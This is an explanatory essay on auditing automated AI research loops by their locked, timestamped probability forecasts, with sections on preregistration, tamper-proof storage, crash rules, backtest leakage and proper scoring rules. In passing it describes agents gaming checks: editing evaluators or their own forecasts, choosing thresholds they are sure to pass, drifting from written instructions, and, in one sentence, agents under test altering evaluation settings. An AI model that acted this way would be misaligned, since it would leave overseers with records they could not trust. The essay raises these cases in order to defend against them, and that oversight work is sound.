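# Grading automated AI research loops on their own past predictions

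## What is scored when a research loop is graded on its forecasts

An automated research loop is an AI system that repeatedly proposes an experiment, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next one. The best-known examples do research on machine learning itself. Each experiment is a change to some training code, and the result is a number that measures the trained model's quality. People usually judge such a system by the best number it reaches. They could also have it record, before each experiment, the probability that the experiment will succeed, and grade it on how closely those probabilities matched the outcomes.

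A *dated forecast* is a probability, an interval or a distribution for a stated outcome. The loop records it with a timestamp before anyone knows the outcome, and never edits it. The *forecast record* is the append-only list of these forecasts with their outcomes. Weather forecasters built up such records decades ago, and much of the theory for interpreting them was developed for forecasts of the probability of rain.

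### One turn of a loop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a simple research loop with three main files. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and evaluation code, and nobody modifies it. The agent, an ordinary coding model such as Claude or Codex, edits `train.py`, which contains the small language model under study and its training setup. The human edits `program.md`, a page of instructions in plain English.

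Each turn of the loop begins when the agent edits `train.py`. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of loops built on Karpathy's framework, gives examples. At iteration 14 of one run, the agent raised a setting from 0.95 to 0.97; the setting controls how long the size of past adjustments influences the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. At iteration 27 it replaced the model's normalisation layers with a simpler kind. After each edit, the new code trains for exactly five minutes. The evaluation code then returns `val_bpb`, or validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. If the number improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it discards the edit. The loop repeats about twelve times an hour, or about a hundred times overnight.

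A forecast should be made between the edit and the training run, when the change is definite but no part of the result exists yet. At iteration 14, the agent could have written "probability 0.6 that this run beats the current best", and the evaluation code would have settled it five minutes later. The agent leaves the evaluation code alone, which matters because an agent that could change it could make its own forecasts come true. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) calls outcomes of this sort "evaluator-owned".

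Karpathy's cycle has no forecasting step, but other loops come close to having one. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent must add to a research log before it submits each experiment. The log's template has room for the motivation, the exact change and the compute budget, and a probability would add only one line. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents register a hypothesis of the form "if X, then Y, because Z", along with the metrics and an estimate of the runtime. The runtime estimate is a small numerical forecast, but the agents give no probability that Y will happen. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) goes further by adding a "predict" step before training, in which a language model compares several proposed changes and only the most promising one is trained. This step ranks the changes but doesn't give probabilities.

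Some critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML, the older practice of automatically searching over model designs and settings. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes AutoML systems as tending to pick changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas a language-model agent can read papers and form a hypothesis about why a change should help. The difference matters here because an agent with a hypothesis can also state how confident it is in it.

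### Four things an overseer could grade

People now grade research loops on their best result. Karpathy's own run did 700 experiments in two days. According to Kahn, it found 20 improvements, and the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. This shows that the loop found something useful that was not just a quirk of the tiny model. But an overseer who sees only the 11% figure knows nothing about the other 680 runs, or about whether the agent could predict which changes would work.

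In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a loop that made an agent follow the scientific method, stating a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before every test. The agent's task was to write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA. Smith then compared the loop with one-shot attempts by the same model from the same prompt. On a held-out benchmark, the best program from the loop and the best one-shot attempt scored within 0.002 of each other. Those scores alone don't show which process had learned from its experiments and which had only drawn many samples.

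A loop's best result is also only informative if the metric behind it is good. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes benchmarks for research agents for covering narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. The criticism is fair, but it applies to forecasts too, since a forecast can be graded only if someone can tell whether it came true.

An overseer could look instead at what the loop's memory currently says about what works. Hugging Face's *Autoresearch for data* describes a loop that records its beliefs and its results in separate files. One is a running diary of what earlier agents tried, how they interpreted it and which ideas looked worth pursuing; another lists every completed run with its recipe and scores. An overseer can use the diary to anticipate what the loop will do next, and a human expert can check it for nonsense. But it is a poor measure of how often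 the loop has been wrong, because beliefs written down after seeing the results tend to fit those results, whether or not the loop expected them.

Explanations are the "because Z" part. They help a human decide whether an idea makes sense and where to look when it fails, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the loop. Smith had the agent fill in a worksheet that reconciled each result with its earlier hypothesis and prediction. The process looked more coherent, but the measured results were worse than those of a stripped-down loop. Ji and Ding, however, found that hiding the hypothesis and the implementation plan from the model that compares proposals reduced its accuracy more than removing any other part of the prompt, so a rationale can help predict what will happen. In that test, a separate model had written the hypotheses after the fact without seeing the outcomes, so the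 finding does not show that a loop's own account of its reasons is faithful. Most explanations can also be stretched to fit different outcomes. For example, "This should stabilise training" fits a good result and, with a little rewording, can also fit a bad one.

A dated forecast is harder to reinterpret after the result is known. If the agent gave a change a 0.7 chance of success and the change failed, both facts stay in the record. Failed changes count too, so a run like Karpathy's would have produced 700 graded forecasts as well as its 20 improvements. An overseer can use these forecasts to learn how much to trust the next 0.7, but not to judge whether the research is any good. A loop that proposed only hopeless changes and gave each a 2% chance of success could build up an excellent forecasting record without discovering anything. The forecasts also don't show why the loop assigned the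 probabilities it did.

### Dawid's prequential approach

Statisticians call this way of judging a forecaster "the prequential approach". Philip Dawid presented it in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), published in the Royal Statistical Society's journal. In a later conference tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid explains that the word joins "predictive" and "sequential".

The idea came partly from medicine. Dawid belonged to a group of doctors and statisticians, hosted by the Royal College of Physicians, that met twice a year to work out how best to use limited medical tests. A discussion of probabilistic predictions there made Dawid wonder when such a prediction has any relation to what one wants to know. That led to a 1982 paper on calibration, and then to the writings of meteorologists, whose ideas Dawid found "much more sensible" than what statisticians were saying.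 The 1984 paper got a cool reception. Dawid tells this story in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), where Shafer recalls colleagues asking how the approach could be fundamental when most of statistics deals with observations in batches.

Dawid and Vovk (1999) state the central rule in *Prequential probability*. A player called Forecaster issues a forecast f₁, Nature reveals the outcome x₁, Forecaster issues f₂, Nature reveals x₂, and so on. The *weak prequential principle* requires that any criterion for how well the forecasts and outcomes agree should depend only on f₁, f₂, … and x₁, x₂, …, and not on the strategy, if any, that produced the forecasts. Scoring that obeys this rule is called prequential.

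It is easier to see what the rule demands from a criterion that breaks it. Suppose someone wants to compare each outcome with the probability that Forecaster would have given it at the very start, before any results came in. Two forecasters can issue identical forecasts from beginning to end and still differ in those starting probabilities, because the probabilities depend on what each would have said had earlier outcomes gone otherwise. So the criterion would give different grades to identical records. (There is also a *strong* principle. It asks that statistical conclusions from the score, such as significance levels, should hold without full knowledge of the probability model behind the forecasts, at least in the long run.)

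This suits a language model rather well. Nobody can write out the joint probability distribution from which a coding agent derives its 0.7, and there may not be one. Dawid and Vovk explicitly allow for that case, giving the example of a weather forecaster who produces a chance of rain each day with no underlying strategy. The principle also lets an overseer keep one running record while the loop changes its prompts, memory or weights, since none of those enter the score. But the score also wouldn't show whether the agent had looked at the result before forecasting it, so the method depends on the forecasts having been made first.

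A further reason to look only at the record is that every experiment in a loop happens once, because each accepted edit changes the code on which the next edit acts. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, addresses the same difficulty in finance. A bank states a probability distribution for next week's return but observes only one return, which in practice can never prove the distribution wrong, and by the following week conditions have changed. Davis therefore proposes asking whether the model has done the job it was built for, rather than whether it is correct, and a long run of forecasts can answer that question. One failed change after a forecast of 0.7 is very weak evidence of a bad forecaster, but twenty failures in forty such forecasts, where about twelve would be expected, suggest that the forecasts were overconfident.

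In the 2022 interview, Dawid called the principle "rather vague" and "a meta-principle more than a principle", and doubted that it had much effect on what anybody does. The principle rules out certain ways of grading but does not determine which of the others to use, and Dawid and Vovk list many criteria that satisfy it. Anyone who grades a research loop still has to pick a score and decide how much evidence is enough.

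Dawid gave a second caveat in the same interview that may matter more in practice. The simple version of the theory covers only forecasts one step ahead. If a forecaster predicts a week ahead every day, he said, the results start to depend on assumptions about the underlying model. The loop in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* fits the simple version because it runs one experiment at a time, to keep cause and effect clear. Karpathy wants the next version of autoresearch to be many agents working in parallel, which would leave many forecasts open at once.

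### Calibration, discrimination and update-only loops

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a loop proposes 40 changes and gives each a 0.7 chance of improving the metric. If it is well calibrated, about 28 of them should work; if only 20 do, it is overconfident. For a case where calibration went well, Davis reproduces the record of a Chicago weather forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976, and whose stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. (Research-loop papers sometimes use the word for something else. The "calibration pass" in *Automating ML for Science* is a check on whether the agent's ideas are bold enough.)

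*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. The loop with 40 forecasts of 0.7 has no discrimination, because it gave the same probability to the changes that worked and the changes that failed. If it had forecast 0.5 every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would still have been useless for deciding which change to run. Scoring rules such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, depend on both calibration and discrimination.

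Discrimination can also decline without the forecaster showing any doubt. Ji and Ding gave a language model pairs of proposed changes and asked which would improve the metric more. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if the two answers agreed. Early in a loop, 82.8% of the verdicts were right. Once three or more successful changes had accumulated, accuracy fell to 56.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the share of pairs on which the two answers agreed rose from 76% to 85%.

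An *update-only loop* keeps its latest beliefs and discards or overwrites the forecasts they replaced. Suppose that on Monday an agent gives a new normalisation layer a 0.7 chance of working, then sees it fail and rewrites its notes to read "normalisation changes rarely help here". Updating the notes is fine, and by Friday they may well be more accurate, but the 0.7 is gone, so nobody can grade the loop on what it expected.

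### Whether to grade the forecasts at all

People who agree on all these definitions can still want different things from the scores. Some would use them as an audit, in which a human or another system reads the forecast record to decide how far to trust the loop, and the loop gains nothing from a good grade. Others would train the loop on the scores, because an agent that knows what will work wastes fewer runs, though rewarding the loop for its score gives it a second target to game. A third group would not score forecasts at all, because they think results are what matter. Karpathy's remark that an agent swarm can "autoresearch" any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate is close to this view, and Smith's experiments are the best evidence for it so far. Smith removed the parts of the scientific method from the loop one at a time and concluded that each had been "essentially theater"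 for the final score. That is a serious objection to making a loop forecast in the hope that it will discover more. It is a much weaker objection to an audit, because an auditor wants the forecasts in order to know when to believe the loop, even if they never improve its runs.

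## Writing, dating and locking the forecasts

A dated forecast helps an auditor only if nobody can argue afterwards about what it meant or when the loop made it. Most of the work therefore comes before the experiment starts. In order, the steps are:

1. Name the outcome and say how the evaluator measures it.
2. Give a probability that the outcome passes a threshold, or an interval with a stated chance of containing it.
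3. Write the rule for resolution, including what happens if the run crashes.
4. Record the time and the version of the loop.
5. Lock the entry.
6. Run the experiment.
7. Have a separate process resolve the forecast.

Scientists who preregister their studies follow much the same routine. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the practices that made preregistration necessary in research on people: stopping data collection when the results look good, changing the outcome being measured, and reporting results selectively. An automated research loop could do the same in each experiment it runs, and it may run a hundred in a night.

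### One experiment, two entries

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, makes a good example because the loop's log is unusually complete. The paper adapts Karpathy's autoresearch to find the best rule for combining 23 professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. The agent edits a single script, `train.R`. A fixed evaluator, `prepare.R`, runs the script on 65 past forecast dates and returns the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical miss, so lower is better. The log lists each attempt's score, a one-line description and a status of keep, discard or crash, but the agent made no forecasts about its own experiments.

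In the fourth experiment of the third run, the agent tried a new way of choosing two tuning settings at once. The new method scored an RMSE of 1.9556, worse than the previous best of 1.4692, and the agent discarded it. The experiment and result are real, but the two entries below are invented examples of what the agent might have written beforehand.

| | Complete entry | Defective entry |
|---|---|---|
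| Experiment | Choose both settings by cross-validation on a coarse 30-point grid; hash of `train.R` attached | Try two-way cross-validation |
| Outcome | RMSE from `prepare.R` over the 65 forecast dates | How well it does |
| Forecast | 0.7 that RMSE is below 1.4692; 80% interval from 1.40 to 1.50 | Should help; RMSE between 1.3 and 2.0 |
| Resolution rule | One run; an error, or no score within 30 minutes, counts as "not below 1.4692" and as outside the interval | None |
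| Time | 14:02:10 on the store's clock; run starts at 14:02:11 | "14:00", which the agent typed at 14:20 with the run half done |
| Loop version | Claude Opus 4.6; hashes of the instructions and of the log up to experiment 3 | "Claude" |
| Place | A store that the agent can add to but not edit | A notes file in the agent's own folder |
| Resolution | Separate process: 1.9556, so no, and outside the interval | The agent: "within the expected range" |

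The defective entry counts as a success, although the change did much worse than averaging the 23 predictions, which scores 1.504. The entry also gives no confidence level for its range, so nobody can say how often such ranges should contain the result. Smith's agent gave ranges that contained between 32% and 61% of its scores, depending on the version of the loop. That would be reasonable for 50% ranges but poor for 80% ranges. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked for 80% intervals, so they could check whether about 80% of them contained the result.

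A probability forecast needs a threshold for success, and whoever picks the threshold has a good deal of control over whether the experiment passes. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents registered each experiment as one statistic, a relation such as "greater than", and a threshold. Four of the proposals tested the same idea. Three used a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth used 8 and failed, though reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. A loop that sets its own threshold can choose one it is certain to pass, forecast 0.99 and get a near-perfect score without any foresight. Using the best score so far as the threshold removes that choice. If the same code gives a slightly different score each time it runs, the threshold should also include a margin for the noise.

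A fixed threshold also settles close cases. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, registered a prediction that a monitor would miss at most 10% of the failures in the game Kangaroo. The monitor missed 4 of 34, about 12%, and the paper lists the prediction as failed, although three misses would have met the threshold.

The agent should finalise the experiment before it states a probability. Kanke asked agents for probabilities only after they had committed to their designs. The order matters even more when the same agent writes the code, because it could forecast a 2% chance of success and then break the script. The complete entry guards against this by including a *hash* of the script. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.

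The forecast also has to be recorded before the agent sees any part of the result. Training code usually prints its progress, so an agent that checks a five-minute run after one minute has already seen much of the answer. A timestamp the agent writes itself doesn't prove the forecast came first, so the store should timestamp the entry on arrival and only then let the run start.

Recording the loop's version can also go wrong. Ning and colleagues requested particular DeepSeek models by name, but the returned records did not show which model had answered. An overseer needs that information for every entry to check later whether a new model forecasts worse than the old one.

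### Keeping the record out of the loop's reach

A forecast's hash has to be stored somewhere the agent cannot change. A hash in the agent's own folder proves little, because an agent that rewrites the forecast can also recompute the hash. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, the job logs include the hash of each registration file along with the hashes of the analysis code.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a stricter version, used in a contest where AI agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. Before a deadline, each agent sends a hash of the round's number, its probabilities and a long random string to a public blockchain. After the deadline, it reveals the probabilities and the string, and a program checks that they produce the same hash. Without the random string, a rival could hash every plausible forecast until one matched. The scheme keeps forecasts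 secret from competitors, which a research loop rarely needs. It also creates a risk that an agent will lock several contradictory forecasts and reveal only the best one, so *Foresight Arena* allows one commitment per agent per round. For most loops, a plain append-only database under someone else's account, with one entry per experiment, would be enough.

Forecasts need closer guarding than results because a lost forecast can't be recovered. In Shin's loop, the agent itself writes each row of the log. An auditor who doubted a score could rerun the saved script and compare, but the rerun wouldn't show what the agent expected when it proposed the change.

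Instructions are a weak substitute for access controls. Shin's instructions prohibited combining the method under study with other methods, but they also encouraged the agent to combine near-misses and try more radical ideas if it got stuck. By experiment 138 of the third run, the agent was blending in a second method, and the score improved. As Shin points out, written instructions do not bind an agent the way executable code does. An agent could similarly drift from an instruction never to edit its forecasts, particularly if it stood to gain from a better forecasting record. In 2026, agents under test accessed and changed evaluation settings.

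The same reasoning applies to the evaluator and to whatever else resolves the forecasts. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark on which agents predict the results of laboratory experiments, the measured results sit in a separate container that the agent never sees. Kanke went further for experiments that had to run from scratch by having a separate agent implement each one, then deleting that agent's results and rerunning its evaluation on a fresh machine. Among the 407 experiments with values from both runs, the number changed in 72 and the yes-or-no outcome in 4. A rerun usually won't catch faulty evaluation code, because the code will give the same wrong answer twice. Shin's arrangement is safer on this point, since a human wrote the evaluator before the search began.

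### Crashed and abandoned runs

Eight of the 661 experiments in Shin's three runs ended in an error or ran past the 30-minute limit. The log lists each with an RMSE of 0.0000. Lower RMSE is better, so a careless resolver would treat the zero as a perfect score and mark the forecast for every crashed experiment as a success. Shin leaves crashes out when comparing scores, in effect treating them as infinitely bad. A forecast record needs to include a rule for crashes before the run starts.

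Under the simplest rule, the forecast is the probability that the run both finishes and beats the best score. A crash then counts as a failure, which is fair because the loop wrote the code that crashed. An overseer who wants to separate bad ideas from bad code can ask for two probabilities, one that the run finishes and one that it beats the best score if it finishes. If these are 0.9 and 0.78, the chance of success is their product, about 0.7.

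Leaving crashes out of the record can make a badly overconfident loop look almost perfectly calibrated. Take the loop that gave each of 40 changes a 0.7 chance of success, when only 20 succeeded. If 12 of the 20 failures were crashes and the loop left them out, the record would contain 20 successes in 28 attempts, or 71%.

It is sensible for the agent to stop a training run that is going badly, but the forecast for that run should then resolve as a failure. If the loop locks a forecast and never starts the experiment, the forecast stays in the record, marked "not run".

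Some benchmarks remove failures for reasons that don't apply to research loops. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, scores predictions only for experiments that the coding agent implemented successfully. That makes sense for testing whether a model can predict the result of an experiment carried out as described. Foresight Arena excludes markets that have not resolved, but its forecasters have no control over whether a market resolves, while a research loop has plenty of control over whether its code runs.

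A forecast can also be missing, for example when a model returns text that can't be read as a probability. Ning and colleagues replaced each invalid response with a fixed fallback and kept it in the count. Without such a rule, a loop could improve its record by not answering hard questions. Clinical trials do something similar when they keep patients who stopped taking the drug in their assigned group.

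### Live forecasts and backtests

Forecasts about world events can take months to resolve. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes how one company avoids this wait. A live tournament takes a few months to show whether a change to its forecasting agent's prompt helped, and by then the news, the questions and the rival bots have changed as well. So the company develops the agent using *backtests*, in which the agent forecasts questions that have already resolved, using only web pages saved before the answers came out. The set holds 1,907 questions, and one pass takes hours and costs about $2,000.

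FutureSearch still treats live tournaments as its "test of record", because the questions are open when the agent forecasts them and someone else scores the forecasts. It reports that backtests rank forecasters in much the same order as live questions, but accepts that a team can overfit any benchmark it keeps testing against. Using both but giving live results more weight seems right, especially given how easily answers leak into backtests.

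Information from after the cutoff can leak into a forecast through search engines, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's "before" filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) therefore supplements the date filter with a language model that looks for leaks in the search results, date limits on the agent's other tools, and a block on the pages that contain the official answer.

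FutureSearch avoids the open web by serving saved pages from its own servers, with a cutoff for each question. But according to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), its search tool ranks results with a live Google search, so a page that became prominent because of later events can rise to the top. Its developers acknowledge this possible leak. The paper's alternative is an archive of pages captured before the cutoff, ranked using only those pages.

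The choice of questions can also leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. That question could resolve so early only if the answer was yes, so a forecaster who knew how the set was made could answer it correctly without knowing anything about Sudan.

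It is hard to measure how much all this inflates a score. A model may do better on older questions because it saw the answers in training, or because its knowledge is more out of date for newer ones, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, and found that outdated knowledge alone can produce this pattern.

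Research loops have less need of backtests than tournament bots do. Karpathy's loop gets its answer in five minutes, so there is little reason to put anything except live forecasts in the record that an auditor reads. Backtests are still useful for trying out a new forecasting prompt on last month's experiments. Each backtest has to restore the code, notes and log to their state before the experiment, and the set has to include discarded changes as well as accepted ones. If it included only accepted changes, the correct forecast would always be that the change was accepted.

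### A holdout after the search

Even an honest record of live forecasts covers only the metric the loop was optimizing. Shin's agent received its score on the same 65 dates hundreds of times, so some of its gains could have come from quirks of those dates. The loop might forecast such gains accurately without having found a better method.

Shin therefore added a *holdout*, a set of data kept out of the search, which used only data up to the end of 2016. Shin assembled the figures for 2017 to 2025 only after the search had finished, and scored the final scripts on them once. The table gives each script's RMSE as a fraction of the RMSE of a simple average of the forecasters' predictions, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

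| | During the search | On the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three runs looked good during the search, but the third did worse than the simple average on the holdout. The other two kept part of their advantage, though 36 quarters is a small sample and neither gain was statistically significant. As with any backtest, the language model may well have known how the euro area economy fared after 2016, even though the agent's folder contained no data from after that year. Shin calls the result a guardrail rather than proof.

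A loop could also forecast its holdout score, provided it locked the forecast before anyone computed the score. This would test whether the loop can predict how much of its improvement carries over to the holdout data.

### Predictions inside the loop

Shin's loop keeps a full log, but the log contains no predictions. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for discovering scientific laws that is built around predictions. Its agent maintains several rival hypotheses, usually six. Each is a *structural causal model*, a diagram of which quantities affect which, with equations for how. The agent looks for an experiment for which the hypotheses give the most different predictions, and commits to a numerical prediction from each before running it. It then compares the predictions with the result, writes down what each hypothesis failed to capture, and revises the hypotheses.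 If a revised version no longer fits the earlier results, the agent discards it.

In one simulated world, the surviving hypotheses predicted the same force between distant particles, but their predicted accelerations at very short range differed by a factor of 2.39. The agent ran its next experiment at that range. One hypothesis's prediction missed by about 4 standard deviations and its rival's by about 12, which was enough to choose between them. A miss of 4 standard deviations is poor for a forecast, but the agent had committed to single numbers with no interval or probability, so its confidence could not be graded.

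Committing in advance does seem to help EvoSCM. When Zhao and colleagues let the agent see each result before explaining it, the score for its explanations fell from 75% to 63%, and its error in predicting new trajectories rose about seventeenfold. Smith's loop, by contrast, did as well without predictions as with them. The difference may be that a missed prediction in EvoSCM leads directly to a change in a particular equation, whereas Smith's agent reconciled its misses on a worksheet. EvoSCM has also run only in simulated environments, which have a definite hidden law to find.

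The evidence EvoSCM carries from round to round contains the experiments and their outcomes but not the predictions, so for an auditor it is still close to an update-only loop. To grade it, someone would have to save each prediction separately and have the agent attach a probability or an interval to it.

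## Choosing a scoring rule and a baseline

An overseer can grade a recorded forecast against its outcome using a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns the pair into a number. The choice of rule matters because an agent that knows how its forecasts will be graded may adjust them to improve its score, and some popular measures reward it for reporting a probability it doesn't believe. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better, though some papers flip the sign.

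### Two scores for yes-or-no forecasts

Let p be the probability the loop gave to success, and let y be 1 if the change improved the metric and 0 if it didn't. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is (p − y)², so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the change works and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. The score for a whole record is the average over its forecasts.

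The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If p is the forecast probability of success, the score is −ln p after a success and −ln(1 − p) after a failure, measured in nats. A forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.357 nats if the change works and 1.204 if it fails.

Take the loop that gave each of 40 changes a 0.7 chance and saw 20 of them work:

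- Brier score: (20 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.49) / 40 = 0.29
- Log score: (20 × 0.357 + 20 × 1.204) / 40 = 0.780 nats

The loop did worse on both measures than a forecaster who gave every prediction a probability of 0.5, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. That forecaster would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693.

The sum of a forecaster's log scores over a record is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. Over 40 runs, the loop's total is 3.49 nats higher than the total for a constant forecast of 0.5, so the constant forecast gave this sequence about 33 times (e^3.49) the probability that the loop gave it.

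### Which measures reward honesty

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the standard theory. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by reporting a probability other than the one it believes. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose the agent believes that a change has a chance q of working, and reports p. It expects to pay (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. Its expected score is therefore

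q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent's report doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so the agent minimizes its expected score only by reporting honestly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give this proof for their forecasting contest. The log score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has its only minimum at p = q.

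The hit rate, the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5, is proper only in the weak sense. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. An agent that believes the probability is 0.55 has the same expected hit rate whichever of the two it reports, so the hit rate neither rewards nor penalizes honesty. The loop with 40 forecasts of 0.7 has a hit rate of 50%. Forecasting 0.99 each time would have left its hit rate unchanged but raised its Brier score from 0.29 to 0.49.

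Giving credit equal to the probability placed on what happened makes things worse, because it rewards exaggerated confidence. An agent that believes an outcome has probability 0.7 expects a credit of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it reports 0.7, and 0.7 if it reports 1.

"Landed inside the range" is improper in the opposite direction, because it encourages vagueness. Smith's agent predicted ranges for AUROC, which always lies between 0 and 1, so it could have been right every time by writing "between 0 and 1". Requiring that 80% of the ranges contain the result doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can give that useless range in four experiments out of five and an absurd one that is sure to miss in the fifth.

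Checking the average width as well is better, but it can still mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts from a process that is harder to predict at some moments than at others, and compared several ways of making 95% intervals. The narrowest intervals averaged 3.79 in width and contained the outcome at the intended 95% rate. The correct intervals, taken from the true distribution, averaged 4.00. The narrowest intervals had a lower average because they shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain.

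Improper scores can also make real forecasts much worse. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, whose stated spread was too small for their errors, and calculated what multiple of that spread would optimize each score. For four proper scores, the best multiple was between 1.62 and 2.41. For a score that counted the probability placed within one millibar of the outcome, it was 0.02, which would have turned already overconfident forecasts into near-certainties.

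### Scoring a predicted change in the metric

To predict the size of an improvement, which a yes-or-no forecast leaves out, the agent can give an interval, graded with the *interval score*. Suppose the agent predicts that the result will fall between L and U with probability 1 − α, and that it is equally likely to fall below L or above U. The score is the width U − L plus, if the result falls outside the interval, 2/α times its distance from the nearer endpoint. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10.

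The multiplier gives the agent a reason to report its interval honestly. Raising U by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by ten times as much whenever the result lies above U. Raising U therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a result above U is more than one in ten. The best U is where that chance is exactly one in ten, which is where the top of an 80% interval should be.

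In the invented entry for Shin's experiment, the agent gave an 80% interval from 1.40 to 1.50 and the result was 1.9556. The score is 0.10 + 10 × 0.4556 = 4.66. If the agent had instead given the defective entry's range of 1.3 to 2.0 as an 80% interval, it would have scored 0.70. The wide range rightly scores better here because the narrow one was badly wrong. Over many experiments, the narrow interval would still score better if misses this large occurred less than about 13% of the time and the other results fell inside it.

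An agent that can state a whole distribution can be graded with the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Pick any threshold z. The forecast distribution F implies a probability F(z) that the result will be z or less, and that probability has a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² dz,

where x is the result and 1{z ≥ x} is 1 if z is at least x and 0 otherwise. There is an easier way to compute it. Take the average distance between the result and a random draw from the forecast, then subtract half the average distance between two independent draws. Suppose the agent had thought an RMSE of 1.45 and one of 1.95 equally likely in Shin's experiment. The first average is 0.256 and half of the second is 0.125, so the CRPS is 0.131. A flat prediction of 1.45 would have scored 0.506, which is simply its error.

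The CRPS uses more of the agent's predicted distribution, but the interval score would be enough for most research loops. An interval fits on one line of a log, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Ning and colleagues used the interval score for forecasts of metric changes in machine-learning experiments, and the results were useful. In one of their studies, wider intervals did not improve coverage.

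### Brier or log?

The Brier score for a single forecast can't exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit. If a change fails after a forecast of 0.99 that it would succeed, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6 nats. After a forecast of 0.999, they are 0.998 and 6.9 nats. After a forecast of 1, the log score is infinite, and the average log score stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

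That severity is defensible, since a loop that calls a failure impossible has made a serious mistake. But one careless forecast of 1.0 can outweigh 700 others, so in practice people limit how extreme a forecast can be. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) raised probabilities below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered those above 0.999 to 0.999. Such limits matter little for research loops. Just over 1% of Shin's experiments crashed or timed out, so a forecast of 0.99 would have been too high even for a change that was certain to help if it ran.

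The log score is worth using when successes are rare. In Karpathy's run, about 3% of the experiments were improvements. If a loop gives each change a 0.1% chance of success when the real chance is 3%, its expected Brier score is only about 3% worse than an accurate forecaster's, but its expected log score is 54% worse. The Brier score therefore barely separates "unlikely" from "practically impossible", and an overseer would care about that difference when a cheap run might produce a large gain.

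Gneiting and Raftery describe this more generally. Suppose an experiment is worth running if its chance of success exceeds the ratio of its cost to the value of a success. The Brier score weights every possible value of that ratio equally, while the log score gives extra weight to values close to 0 and 1. A loop with very cheap runs has a ratio close to 0.

Using a proper score seems to matter more than which one is used. Turtel and colleagues trained the same open-weight language model five times on 7,076 questions about news events, each time rewarding it with a different strictly proper score, and then tested the models on 965 new questions. The model trained on the Brier score had a Brier score of 0.1648, and the one trained on the log score had 0.1653. The log-score model was better calibrated, and the Brier-score model was slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones.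 The untrained model scored 0.186, and giving every question 27%, the share of "yes" answers in the training set, would have scored 0.204. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per score, so the small gaps may be chance.

An overseer can calculate several scores from the recorded probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. The overseer should name one as the primary score in advance, because otherwise it's too easy to pick the most flattering one later.

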